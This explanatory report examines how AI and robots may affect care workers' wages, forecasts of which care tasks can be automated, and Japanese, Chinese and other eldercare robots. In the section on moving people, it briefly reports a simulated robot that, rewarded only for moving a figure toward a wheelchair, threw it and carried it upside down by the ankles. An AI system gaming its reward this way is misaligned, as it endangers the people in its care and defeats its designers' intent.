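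Something similar could happen within a rich country. If most of the gains from AI go to people who own shares, a pensioner who owns none has no extra income to spend on an aide. The income effect would then raise demand for whatever shareholders want, which might be personal chefs rather than care.

### Whether computing power can replace a carer

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that machines will eventually be able to do any job, including physical ones, given enough computing power. He grants that the human touch of a therapist or healthcare provider may be impossible to copy, but thinks a machine's other strengths can make up for its absence. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, never tires and knows the patient perfectly. In his model, the lack of human touch only increases the computing power a machine needs to do the job acceptably.

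The cost of the computing power needed to replace a person's work limits what that person can earn. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Machines eventually take on all types of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them for a wage equal to the cost of the computing power they save. Some supplementary work, such as hospitality, may be left entirely to people, but it pays less than the machine alternative would cost, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

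In this model, the economy keeps growing as computing power expands, but wages level off, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages still end up at least as high as before AI, because workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But that argument depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources, and wages in any one occupation, such as aides, could still fall.

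Labour earns two-thirds of income in Aghion and colleagues' simulation but almost nothing in Restrepo's model. The main reason is that Aghion and colleagues assume there are always some tasks that no machine can do, while Restrepo assumes machines can do every task at a finite cost.

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that AI cannot do some tasks, however cheap computing becomes. He separates knowledge that people have written down from skills they can learn only from first-hand experience, such as noticing that a patient who claims to be fine is not. AI learns from records, and he argues that no record contains the experience behind such skills. He concludes that AI produces nothing useful in tasks that need both the knowledge and the skills, if one cannot replace the other.

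Wong then applies the cost disease to skills. As machines take over other tasks, spending shifts to the ones only people can do. In his main simulation, pay for first-hand skill rises to about 4.5 times its pre-AI level. Pay for ordinary cognitive skill dips at first, then rises to about 3.3 times its pre-AI level. He expects prices in eldercare and long-term care to rise faster than general wages.

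These numbers depend heavily on how much work people keep. Pay for first-hand skill ends up at 2.6 times its original level if 65 percent of tasks remain permanently human, and at 15 times if only 25 percent do. Wong warns against treating the higher figure as a precise prediction. If the tasks left to people mostly require written-down knowledge, cognitive skill ends up earning 36 percent more than first-hand skill, rather than 28 percent less as in the main simulation.

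The weak point is that Wong assumes, without measuring it, that AI has no first-hand skill. A robot working in care homes could record the postures of thousands of patients and what happened to those patients afterwards. Families would judge the robot by whether it noticed that their mother was ill, regardless of what it had learned from. Wong also models a typical worker who has both kinds of skill, so his results show what each skill earns but not whether aides' pay would catch up with accountants'.

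### The wage ceiling

Suppose a machine gives acceptable care for m dollars an hour, and a buyer will pay up to p dollars an hour more for a person. The buyer will hire a person only if that person costs no more than m + p dollars an hour, so a human caregiver cannot earn more than that.

Suppose a machine costs $6 an hour and buyers will pay $5 an hour more for a person. The most they will pay for a person is then $11 an hour, about 36 percent below the median American aide's wage of $17.21. For aides to keep that wage, buyers would have to value a person at least $11.21 an hour more than the machine. What buyers pay also has to cover the agency's costs. If these are $4 an hour, an aide can earn at most $7 of the $11.

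The ceiling varies because some buyers would pay more than others for a person. Suppose a town buys 100 hours of care a day, and the buyers of 40 of those hours would pay $15 an hour extra for a person, while the rest would pay only $5 extra. The ceilings are then $21 for the first group and $11 for the second. If aides can earn $17.21 elsewhere, machines take over 60 of the hours, and the aides who remain can keep their wage. If aides have nowhere else to go, they compete for work until the wage falls to $11, a cut of more than a third. At that wage, people provide all 100 hours again and every aide keeps a job.

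The economists disagree mainly about m and p. Imas expects the premium to grow as people become richer. Restrepo treats it as the cost of the extra computing power needed to make up for the missing person, so the ceiling eventually stops rising. Wong thinks m is infinite for some tasks, so they have no ceiling.

The ceiling applies to each task separately. A machine that does laundry for $2 an hour does not hold down an aide's wage if she can spend the whole day bathing clients and no machine can do that for less than $30 an hour. In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage ceiling also depends on which of her tasks would be most expensive to automate. Cheap machines for indirect care could therefore leave aides' wages unchanged, provided there is enough direct care to fill their hours.

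### When AI would raise care wages and when it would lower them

| | Care wages tend to rise if | Care wages tend to fall if |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | They do other work well but direct care badly | They give acceptable direct care cheaply |
| Premium for a person | It is large and grows with income | It is small or fixed |
| Jobs elsewhere | They are plentiful and pay better | They are scarce, so displaced workers turn to care |
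| Gains from AI | They reach people who need care, directly or through taxes | They go mostly to owners of capital |
| Public payers | They insist on a person and raise their rates | They accept machines or freeze their rates |

AI may affect aides by removing jobs elsewhere before any machine can bathe a client. If the jobs that pull up care wages in Baumol's model disappear, the people who held them will compete with aides for work, and few rules would keep them out. For example, if 2 percent of America's roughly 160 million nonfarm workers lost their jobs and a quarter of them looked for work as aides, 800,000 people would be applying to join an occupation of 4.3 million.

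Imas told Patel that automation gradually replaced telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, and that most found other work but at lower pay. He thinks a slow decline of this kind could be among the worst outcomes, because it never seems urgent enough for governments to act.

Care wages could also rise for years and then fall. Restrepo considers a future in which computing power is plentiful, so machines take over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Workers whose skills are still needed earn extra because those skills are scarce, but they lose the extra pay once machines can do the last of their tasks. Aides might earn this extra pay for a decade while machines take over everything except direct care, then lose it when machines can do that too.

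## Forecasts of which care tasks can be automated

How long people keep doing care work depends partly on which of its tasks machines can do. Researchers usually forecast this by listing a job's tasks, asking experts or an AI model to rate how much of each task technology could do, and adding up the ratings. The total is the job's exposure, the share of its tasks that a technology could do or speed up. A job with high exposure will not necessarily disappear.

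### From rated tasks to rated jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made this kind of forecast famous with a 2013 Oxford working paper, *The Future of Employment*. Machine learning researchers read descriptions of 70 American occupations and judged 37 of them fully automatable. Frey and Osborne trained an algorithm on these judgements to estimate the probability of full automation for 702 occupations. They concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within "perhaps a decade or two".

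American employment grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). This doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what technology could do, not what employers would do with it. A more serious criticism, made by Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues in *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), is that Frey and Osborne treated the 70 judgements as objective facts and that many later studies reused them.

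The results for care depend heavily on the method. In *The future of unpaid work*, Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023) matched household tasks with similar paid jobs and looked up those jobs in three sets of automation scores, all based on Frey and Osborne's work.

| Scores | Adult care | Physical childcare |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, American job descriptions | 52% | 8% |
| Nomura Research Institute, Japanese job descriptions | 6% | 0.3% |
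| UK Office for National Statistics, English jobs scored by task | 54% | 56% |

The first two rows use the same method, but adult care drops from 52 to 6 percent when the job descriptions are Japanese. In the third row, childcare goes from almost impossible to automate to slightly easier than adult care. The method in that row gives nearly every household task between 50 and 70 percent, so it barely distinguishes childcare from cleaning.

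The rows also measure different things. The first two give the probability that a machine could do the whole job, while the third gives the share of the job a machine could do. A 52 percent chance for an aide's job means that machines might be able to do all of it, not that they will do 52 percent of it.

### Current estimates for carers

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used an AI model instead of a panel of experts to classify 18,797 work tasks by their exposure to automation in each of 124 economies. A task counts as exposed if existing technology could take over a meaningful part of it in that country at acceptable quality and cost.

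In high-income countries, 35 percent of personal care workers' tasks are exposed, compared with 92 percent for general office clerks. The 35 percent covers both aides and childcare workers, because the international job classification puts them in the same group. The figure is 34 percent for health professionals, who include nurses and doctors, and 43 percent for teaching professionals, who include nursery teachers. In low-income countries, the figure for personal care workers is 6 percent.

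These percentages count tasks, not hours, so a task that takes five minutes a week can count as much as one that takes all morning. They are also less precise than they look. A second AI model classified about 18,000 of the same cases and agreed with the first only 75 percent of the time on whether the task was exposed. Garg and colleagues also calculated exposure by industry, linking tasks to industries in a different way, and got just 19 percent for residential care.

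The *Atlas* includes robots, and physical machinery accounts for about a quarter of exposed tasks in high-income countries. But an AI model rated what robots can do, and nobody tested a robot on the tasks. Garg and colleagues also find that technology is more likely to assist workers in care than in clerical jobs, where it mostly replaces them.

Most other measures leave robots out. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting American occupations into four categories of AI exposure, from low to very high. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five measures. One links ten uses of AI to the abilities a job needs, and two are based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two draw on records of what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The bureau ranks occupations on each measure, takes the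 median rank for each type of evidence, and groups occupations with similar results.

None of the five measures covers robots, so a robot that could bathe people perfectly would not change an aide's category. The ILO's 2025 index also covers only generative AI. A low rating on these measures may therefore mean only that a job is physical, and BLS warns that a low rating does not make a job safe.

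All five measures also treat a job as a set of separate tasks. An aide who washes a client may notice a new bruise and ask how he got it. Washing, checking the skin and talking are three items on a task list, but a machine that took over the washing could make the other two harder.

The Claude and Copilot records show what people ask for, but not whether those people do the job the request relates to. A question about medicines might come from a nurse or a patient's daughter. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes a more direct approach, a survey in which nearly 14,000 American workers reported which of their occupation's ten most important tasks AI regularly helped them with. The survey is better evidence of current use, but it cannot show what machines will be able to do next.

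### What 65 experts expected

Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked about unpaid work at home, which earlier forecasts had ignored. They recruited 65 AI experts from universities, corporate research and business (29 in the UK and 36 in Japan, according to Jesus College, Oxford) and sought similar numbers of women and men. The study ran from September 2020 to June 2021 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person.

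In the first of three rounds, the researchers interviewed ten of the experts and drew up a list of 17 tasks, 12 of them housework and five care. In the second round, all 65 experts estimated what percentage of the time people spend on each task could be automated in five and in ten years. Those who gave the highest and lowest estimates explained their reasons. In the third round, 57 of the experts changed at least one answer, and the estimates moved somewhat closer together.

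On average, the experts judged that 39 percent of the time spent on a task would be automatable within ten years. The figure was 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care.

| Task | Automatable in 5 years | Automatable in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
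| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
| Escorting a child outside the home | 14% | 24% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

The 39 percent average gives every task equal weight, so mending clothes counts as much as cooking. Averaged over all the tasks, individual experts' forecasts of the share of time that could be automated in ten years ranged from 9 to 72 percent. Experts in corporate research, who were the most likely to make confident technical predictions, averaged 35 percent, compared with 40 percent for academics and 42 percent for people in business.

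British experts averaged 42 percent and Japanese experts 36 percent, with nearly all of the difference coming from the men. Women in both countries averaged about 38 percent, while men averaged 46 percent in the UK and 35 percent in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men saw little demand for machines to do domestic work because they do so little of it themselves. Working-age men in Japan spend 18 percent as much time on domestic work as women do, compared with 56 percent in the UK. This explanation is tentative because the sample was small and not random, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as age.

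The experts' reasons make the care figures harder to interpret. The researchers had told them to consider only what was technically possible, but most explanations for low care scores cited other concerns, such as privacy, the effect on a child's development, and whether people would accept a machine looking after a child. One expert called care "the very last thing society will ever accept as suitable for automated services". Some mentioned what the child might want, but none mentioned what an elderly person might want.

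The 21 percent for physical childcare therefore combines a forecast of what machines will be able to do with a forecast of what parents will accept. The experts may have thought machines would be technically capable of more. The combined figure may be more useful for planning care services than a purely technical estimate, but it can't be used to work out how much more childcare would be automated if parents became more willing.

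### How many hours this could free

Hertog and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Delphi study, estimated how much time automation could save. They used time diaries kept by adults aged 20 to 59 in the UK in 2014–15 and in Japan in 2016. They reduced the time recorded for each task by that task's automation score, so a score of 60 percent cut an hour to 24 minutes.

All three sets of scores gave a total saving of 50 to 60 percent. Among people who did any unpaid work, Japanese women would save about 3.5 hours on an average weekday, British women about three hours, British men an hour and a half, and Japanese men just under an hour. The totals agree because the differences between the scores largely cancel out across tasks. The estimate for adult care alone is very uncertain. An hour of adult care would shrink to 29 minutes with Frey and Osborne's scores but only to 56 minutes with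 the Japanese scores.

The researchers then counted people who were neither studying nor in the labour market and who would gain more than four free hours between 8 am and 8 pm. On this basis, up to 9.3 percent of women in Japan and 5.8 percent in the UK could take a full-time or part-time job. Women at the age when many have young children would save the most time but were among the least likely to be able to take a job, because their remaining childcare was spread through the day.

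Hertog and colleagues call these figures an upper bound. They assume that every household buys the machines whatever they cost, and that everyone with enough free time takes a job. The scores also come from businesses, where a machine can wash sheets for hundreds of people. Some of the matches are crude. The score for household shopping, for example, comes from janitors, cleaners and maids. The Delphi panel rated household tasks directly, which may partly explain why its average was lower.

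### The five-year forecasts fall due

The Delphi panel's five-year forecasts reached their target dates between September 2025 and June 2026. The panel forecast that technology could save 24 percent of the time spent on adult care, or about 14 minutes in every hour, and 12 percent of the time spent on physical childcare, or about seven minutes. The researchers defined automation broadly, as any use of AI, which makes the forecasts easier to meet.

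For adult care, the forecast's accuracy depends on what the carer does, and it was probably too high for hands-on care. In 2026 families can buy sensors that detect falls, pill dispensers that give reminders, and chatbots that draft letters to insurers or explain a diagnosis. These might save 14 minutes an hour for a son who mostly arranges appointments and checks on his father. But they would save hardly any time for a daughter who spends the hour getting her mother washed, dressed and to the toilet, because no robot in ordinary household use does this work.

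The forecast was almost certainly too high for physical childcare. Parents can buy cots that rock a crying baby and machines that mix formula, but neither product can change a nappy or put a coat on a two-year-old. Both were also already on sale in 2020, so they don't count as new savings.

By contrast, the panel probably underestimated how much teaching could be automated. It answered before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and expected 27 percent of the time spent teaching a child to be automatable in five years. Chatbots can now explain fractions, set practice questions and mark the answers at any hour. It could be technically feasible for them to take over more than a quarter of the time parents spend helping older children with schoolwork, though they can do much less for a three-year-old.

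Time-use data cannot yet show whether the forecasts are right. The American Time Use Survey for 2023–24 ended before the forecast dates, and it does not measure how long care would have taken without technology. Eldercare providers in the survey reported 3.9 hours a day. If technology had already saved them 24 percent of their time, the figure would have been about 5.1 hours without it. A later survey could also miss a real saving if carers used the time for more care, or if the people they looked after had become frailer.

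The experts forecast which tasks could be automated, but households can take a very long time to adopt the machines that would do them. Hertog and colleagues date the dishwasher to 1903. In 2014 only 25 percent of Japanese households had one, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who suggest that small homes and the low cost of women's labour may explain this. They also cite a finding that Japanese households were more likely to own a dishwasher when the woman earned more, while her income made no such difference to owning an air conditioner. A time-saving machine is worth buying only to someone who values the time, and the person who decides whether to buy a dishwasher may not be the one who washes the dishes.

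### What the American job projections assume

Official projections show paid care work growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of home health and personal care aides would rise 17 percent between 2024 and 2034, from 4.35 million to 5.09 million. This gain of 739,800 was the largest projected for any occupation, according to BLS (2026). BLS's earlier *Occupations with the most job growth, 2023 and projected 2033* put the gain at 820,500. The newest projection, for 2025 to 2035, is 847,300, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026).

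The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 765,800 openings for aides a year between 2024 and 2034, only about 74,000 of them from growth in the number of jobs. Most of the rest arise when aides change occupation or leave the labour force. Even if machines removed the need for any extra aides, agencies would still have to fill roughly 690,000 openings a year.

The job projections are hard to reconcile with the Delphi forecasts, because the saving in care hours that would stop job growth is much smaller than the one the experts thought possible. If clients in 2034 wanted the hours of care implied by the projected 5.09 million aides, technology that saved 15 percent of those hours would cancel the projected growth. A 35 percent saving, the panel's ten-year figure for adult care, would reduce the number of aides needed to 3.3 million, about a million fewer than in 2024. This is not a prediction,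 because the panel was rating family care and cheaper care would lead people to buy more of it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment. It acknowledges that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. Faster productivity growth would change the job projections only if it varied by industry. The bureau has no data on how large that variation might be and leaves it out.

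If AI makes offices more productive but not care, workers may move into care, as in Baumol's model, and the projection could be too low. Good care robots would instead reduce the number of care jobs. The bureau already expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100 by 2035, partly because of automation, but it assumes full employment, so its projections exclude the possibility that many people lose their jobs and cannot find others.

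### Assumptions that progress has overtaken

The oldest assumption is that routine work is the easiest to automate and that work involving people is the hardest. Frey and Osborne rated occupations as somewhat less likely to be automated if they required persuasion, negotiation or social perceptiveness. Language models can now persuade, negotiate and respond to signs of distress in what someone writes. In care, software is limited more by the need for physical work than by the need for social skill. An AI model can draft a care plan in seconds, but an aide may still have to turn the client in bed every two hours to carry it out.

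Exposure scores also go out of date. The theoretical measures in the BLS categories assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and one of them used GPT-3.5 to rate the tasks. Newer models can interpret images, hold spoken conversations and use other software to finish long tasks, so the scores probably understate how much of a nurse's or care manager's paperwork AI could do. They are less misleading for an aide who spends most of her day on physical care.

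One Delphi expert thought most manual tasks could be automated if people designed a suitable environment around them. Robots that learn from examples now need less of this preparation, so furniture and clutter are smaller obstacles than they were in 2020. Moving a frail person is still much harder than moving a chair, because the person can be hurt, may resist and must consent.

The experts' doubts about cost and acceptance have held up better. Several said that the cost to households would limit automation more than the engineering would. Better robots may also do little to raise the low forecasts for childcare, since many of the experts thought parents would not want a robot looking after their child.

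## Robots that lift, move and watch older people

Engineers have been building robots for the physical care of older people for about 20 years, especially in Japan. Japan's economy ministry says a robot must sense information, decide what to do based on it and respond with a physical action. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition alongside the government's list of care robots. The list includes bed sensors, although most of them only send alerts. Headlines saying that most Japanese nursing homes use robots refer mainly to sensors.

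### Lifting

Many early projects tackled lifting, one of the most exhausting tasks in care. In 2009, RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, announced RIBA, a robot that could carry a person of up to 61 kg from a bed to a wheelchair and back, according to RIKEN's *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009). Its successor, RIBA-II, could lift 80 kg from bedding on the floor, a job that RIKEN (2011) said care staff did about 40 times a day.

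RIBA had two human-like arms fitted with touch sensors. A worker brought the robot to the bedside and started a movement that its engineers had programmed. The robot put its arms under the person, lifted and turned them, and lowered them into a wheelchair. The touch sensors gave the robot feedback during the lift and picked up the operator's instructions (Mukai, Hirano and colleagues, 2011, *Realization and Safety Measures of Patient Transfer by Nursing-Care Assistant Robot RIBA*). *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worker still had to help, for example by lifting the patient's legs, and to adjust the movement for differences such as height.

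RIBA bore the patient's weight, but a worker had to stay for the whole transfer. Such a robot saves labour only when the lift would otherwise need two people. It also follows a programmed movement, so a worker needs to step in if the patient stiffens or slides.

Robear followed in 2015 and weighed 140 kg. IMechE's *Japanese engineers develop nursing care robot* lists its motors' very low gear ratios among the features that let it apply force gently. A push from the patient can travel back through the joint, so the arm gives way a little. Robear never became a product, and RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015) calls it experimental, although Fetterolf and colleagues list "Robo-bear" among current commercial examples.

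Wearable supports take some of the strain off a carer's back as she lifts. HAL, a suit made by the Japanese company Cyberdyne, detects faint electrical signals on the skin as the wearer starts to move, and its motors add force to the movement. Takahashi found Cyberdyne suits in use at a Tokyo nursing home in 2018. Because the worker has to put the suit on first, it is more practical for an hour of lifting than for a single lift.

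Hug, a machine sold to nursing homes, is much simpler than RIBA. It is a wheeled frame with a padded support. A resident sitting on the bed leans forward onto the pad, and the worker presses a button to raise the resident. The worker then wheels the frame around and lowers the resident into a chair. Hug does not need to recognize a body or plan a path, because the worker does both.

### Why a person is harder to move than a box

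A robot that lifts a person, unlike one that lifts a box, has to handle a body that bends. Miller and colleagues, mainly at Waseda University in Tokyo and the University of Edinburgh, trained a robot in simulation to move a human figure with 15 joints. In a comparison version, the reward for transport depended only on getting the figure closer to the wheelchair. The robot threw the figure in some runs, and in one it carried the figure upside down by the ankles. The engineers had to add rewards for keeping the figure close and following a sensible path.

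Even a smooth movement can hurt someone with a sore hip or thin skin. People can also refuse to be moved, as when a resident with dementia agrees to get up and then grabs the bed rail. A good carer stops, talks to her and tries again. A robot would have to distinguish fear from stiffness and detect when to stop trying.

Cramped rooms also cause trouble for carers, and a large robot has even less room to manoeuvre. A National Research Council study cited by Fetterolf and colleagues found that carers in private homes often work in small, crowded rooms, in awkward positions and without lifting equipment. It also reported that carers who spend much of their time moving, bathing and dressing people have among the highest rates of muscle and joint injuries.

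For robots that lift people, rare mistakes matter most. A robot that does 40 lifts a day and completes 99.9 percent of them safely would have an accident about every 25 days. That rate could be acceptable in a warehouse, where the robot drops a box, but an old woman who breaks her hip may never walk again.

### Walking, washing, toileting and eating

Other machines each help with a single daily task. Motorized walking frames steady people indoors or carry their shopping outside. Bathing machines help a worker get a resident into and out of the water, but the worker still does most of the washing. Feeding robots, such as Secom's My Spoon, launched in 2002, are for people who cannot use their arms. They bring food to the mouth when the user moves a joystick, though someone may still need to watch for choking.

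Toileting machines include adjustable toilets that dispose of waste, and sensors that predict when a person needs to go. *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a set of slides from Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省), reports that these sensors cut wasted trips to the toilet and saved about three minutes per worker per shift.

### Watching at night

A common bed sensor is a thin pad under the mattress that picks up vibrations from breathing and movement. Software uses the vibrations to estimate whether the resident is asleep, awake, sitting up or out of bed. If she sits up and staff have marked her as likely to fall, the system alerts a worker on a phone or other screen. Experience Life's *Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes?* describes such systems as the most popular care robots in Japan.

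When a sensor sends an alert, a worker has to judge how urgent it is, walk to the room and help the resident to the toilet or back to bed. A resident who gets up quickly may fall before anyone arrives. False alarms waste time and lead staff to ignore alerts. If two residents get up at once, one may have to wait for help, because the sensor cannot physically assist either of them.

The main gain from monitors is that staff can stop waking people to check on them. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) asked about this in a late 2025 survey, *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). Of the services using monitors, 40 percent had replaced fixed rounds with visits based on residents' condition, and 36 percent made rounds less often. A quarter had not changed their rounds, and only 3 percent had cut night staff. Just a third of the services that had bought monitors had enough to watch every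 resident.

### Japan's subsidies and what homes bought

Japan's economy and health ministries drew up a list of priority tasks for care robots in 2012. They have revised it several times and now refer to care "technology" instead of robots, according to 経済産業省・厚生労働省's *「ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野」を改訂しました*. The economy ministry mainly supports development and the health ministry mainly supports adoption.

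Eggleston and colleagues report that development funding for the chosen tasks began in April 2013. Some prefectures started subsidizing purchases in 2015, and in 2017 they typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (roughly $1,000) per robot. The limits are now 1 million yen for lifting and bathing machines and 300,000 yen for most others, and subsidies cover at least three-quarters of the price for homes that meet certain conditions.

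Early adoption was slow. A 2019 study cited in Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2024) found that only about 10 percent of eldercare facilities had introduced any care robot. Experience Life reports that almost three-quarters of nursing homes had done so in 2022, but its figure excludes other facilities. The health ministry's survey shows what residential services had by late 2025. The last two columns also include buyers among home-visit and day services, which were fewer.

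| Machine | Residential services that have it | Buyers no longer using it | Average price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47% | 2% | ¥254,000 |
| Bathing | 26% | 3% | ¥3,318,000 |
| Lifting and transfer | 16% | 19% | ¥570,000 |
| Walking | 4% | 12% | ¥518,000 |
| Toileting | 2% | 13% | ¥418,000 |

Monitoring was up from 30 percent three years earlier. Only about a third of the services contacted replied, and those interested in technology may have been more likely to do so. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that in another national survey, from October 2025, 66.7 percent of residential homes used a bed sensor every day and 9.1 percent a transfer aid. The levels differ between the two surveys, but in both, sensors are far more common than lifting machines, even though lifting machines qualify for bigger subsidies.

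Price is the most common obstacle. Among services with no care technology, 68 percent told the health ministry that it cost too much to buy, and 28 percent said no product suited the way they worked. Of those that had never applied for a subsidy, about half said there was nothing they wanted to buy, so a larger subsidy would not help them.

The government pays for all this because it expects to run short of carers. In its slides, the ministry adds up prefectures' estimates and concludes that Japan will need 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. The gap has since widened slightly. The number of care workers fell by about 29,000 in 2023 and rose by only 487 in 2024, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026).

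Japan also aims to provide care with 20 percent less working time by 2040. If it succeeded, it would need about 2.18 million care workers, close to the 2.13 million it has now. The savings measured so far are much smaller. In 38 facilities, monitoring sensors saved each night worker an average of 17 minutes, or 3.5 percent of an eight-hour shift. A recent support package focuses on monitors, intercoms and record-keeping software because the ministry regards their time savings as proven.

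### Three robots in one nursing home

In his 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the anthropologist James Wright describes what happened when a Japanese nursing home tried care robots. He spent three months with the engineers running a large government care-robot project, then seven months at a home near Tokyo that he calls Sakura. The home tested Hug, Paro (a robotic seal) and Pepper (a humanoid robot) for six weeks each.

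The care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots. Wright had expected them to welcome it because over 80 percent of them had back pain. Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that they wanted to care with their own hands and that one thought Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

Hug also created extra work for staff. In *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of the book, Hundt (2024) notes that staff had to bring the machine to the resident before each move, and that it was too big for some rooms and corridors. Using Hug left less time for the jokes and gossip that usually go with a lift. All three robots needed people to clean, store, update and move them.

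Pepper helped with recreation sessions. Paro, a robotic seal, was popular with some residents, including a woman with dementia who wanted to eat with it and take it to her room. Some staff thought the seal was good for her, while others worried that she was withdrawing from people. The home's director decided that none of the robots had saved enough labour, and the home did not adopt them.

But the staff were open to other technology. They already kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners. Nobody at Sakura considered mopping the floor central to the job. Whether a technology was used for direct or indirect care predicts the staff's choices better than how well it was engineered.

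Hundt, a roboticist, admires the book but objects that it pays too little attention to residents' views. The woman with Paro may have found the seal soothing, or used it as an excuse to leave a noisy room. The same objection applies to Hug, since the remark about luggage came from a worker, not a resident. A resident embarrassed to be lifted by hand might prefer a machine.

Hundt also considers what supporters of care robots would say, namely that computer vision took decades to become practical and that prices fall as production grows. He accepts that better motors, batteries and AI could solve some of the problems, but doesn't think this justifies buying machines that don't yet work well.

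Sakura was only one home, and six weeks is barely enough to get used to a new machine. A home with wider corridors might have kept Hug. The national figures partly support Wright, because buyers have given up lifting machines about ten times as often as monitors. But four in five buyers still use their lifting machines, and 84 percent said the machines had reduced the strain on staff.

Wright (2019), in *Robots vs migrants?*, used the same fieldwork to challenge the common assumption that Japan must choose between robots and foreign carers.

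### What a useful hour costs

For a labour-saving machine, a useful hour is an hour of work that someone no longer has to do. Lifting machines in the health ministry's survey cost 570,200 yen on average. According to the ministry's slides, such a machine saves nine minutes each time it lets one worker instead of two take a resident to the toilet.

A machine that lasted five years, needed no repairs and helped with four toilet visits a day would cost about 114,000 yen a year and save 219 hours, which works out to 520 yen per hour saved. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, according to Eggleston and colleagues, and their pay has risen since, so the machine would pay for itself. A three-quarters subsidy would cut the home's own cost to 130 yen per hour saved.

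The result depends on small amounts of time. If fetching the machine and putting it away took five of the nine minutes, the cost before subsidy would rise to about 1,170 yen an hour, more than the 2017 wage, so a machine stored at the far end of the corridor may never pay for itself. If staff used it only once a day, each useful hour would cost about 2,080 yen even with no time lost.

Bed sensors do worse on cost per hour saved. If one night worker covers 20 beds, each with a sensor at the average price, and saves 17 minutes a night, each hour saved costs nearly 10,000 yen. Homes must also be buying sensors for other reasons, and 74 percent of homes with monitors said the devices had helped prevent accidents or near misses.

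### Humanoids in 2026

The newest machines are humanoids, general-purpose robots with arms and a roughly human shape. In filmed demonstrations, engineers choose the conditions and can try again after a failure, yet news reports often treat the robots as if they were ready for work. Some robots rely on a remote operator, who sees through their cameras and controls their movements. Unsupervised use is much harder, because nobody is standing by to correct a mistake.

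In November 2026 Miller and colleagues reported that a humanoid robot had moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help during the transfer, which they believe is a first. The robot, AIREC, learned the task in simulation, reaching competitive performance in about an hour on a single graphics card. The engineers then replayed the movement on the real robot, which did not adjust it in response to the mannequin, and the same recording sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

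The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, and 凤凰网 reports that its wrists and knees were loosely tied to make it easier to handle. RIBA had lifted people four times as heavy 17 years earlier, though with a carer helping. AIREC can carry at most about 35 kg. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person would take about 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, but its motors are rated for 220. The calculation seems to put the person's full weight on each arm, but the motors would still fall slightly short if the arms shared the weight equally.

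Stronger motors already exist, so safety is the harder problem. Neural networks like AIREC's come with no guarantee that the robot will still move safely if the situation changes slightly. Miller and colleagues also think the robot needs touch sensors all over its body before it handles people. They prefer a humanoid to a hoist because a humanoid could eventually do many care tasks, but a hoist can already lift a real person.

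China is testing care robots in nursing homes and community centres. The news site 凤凰网 describes two series of humanoid robots, Tianshu and Tianji, from a Shenzhen company. They are designed to help with toileting, bathing, feeding, dressing and transfers. The site reports that similar products have reduced the strain on staff in pilots, but gives no figures for how often staff use the robots or have to intervene. South Korea's best-known eldercare robot, Hyodol, is a talking doll that doesn't lift people.

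Humanoids in Japanese care have mostly started with indirect care. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows a wheeled humanoid carrying dishes in a trial at a Nagoya hospital. For *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은* (서, 2026), a reporter watched a robot in Japan shake out a T-shirt and spread it flat. Its developers said they wanted it to take over work that care staff need not do themselves. The care-home operator Charm Care is investing 300 million yen in the robot maker donut robotics and has been trying out its humanoid since July 2026, according to a company press release, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026).

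NEO is a humanoid robot meant to do chores in private homes. Its maker, 1X, began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000 per robot and offered to have its staff operate the robot remotely for tasks it had not learned. Someone in another city or country can then do the housework, but that person still has to be paid. Remote operation also lets a stranger see inside the home, which is a greater privacy concern in a bedroom than in a laundry room.

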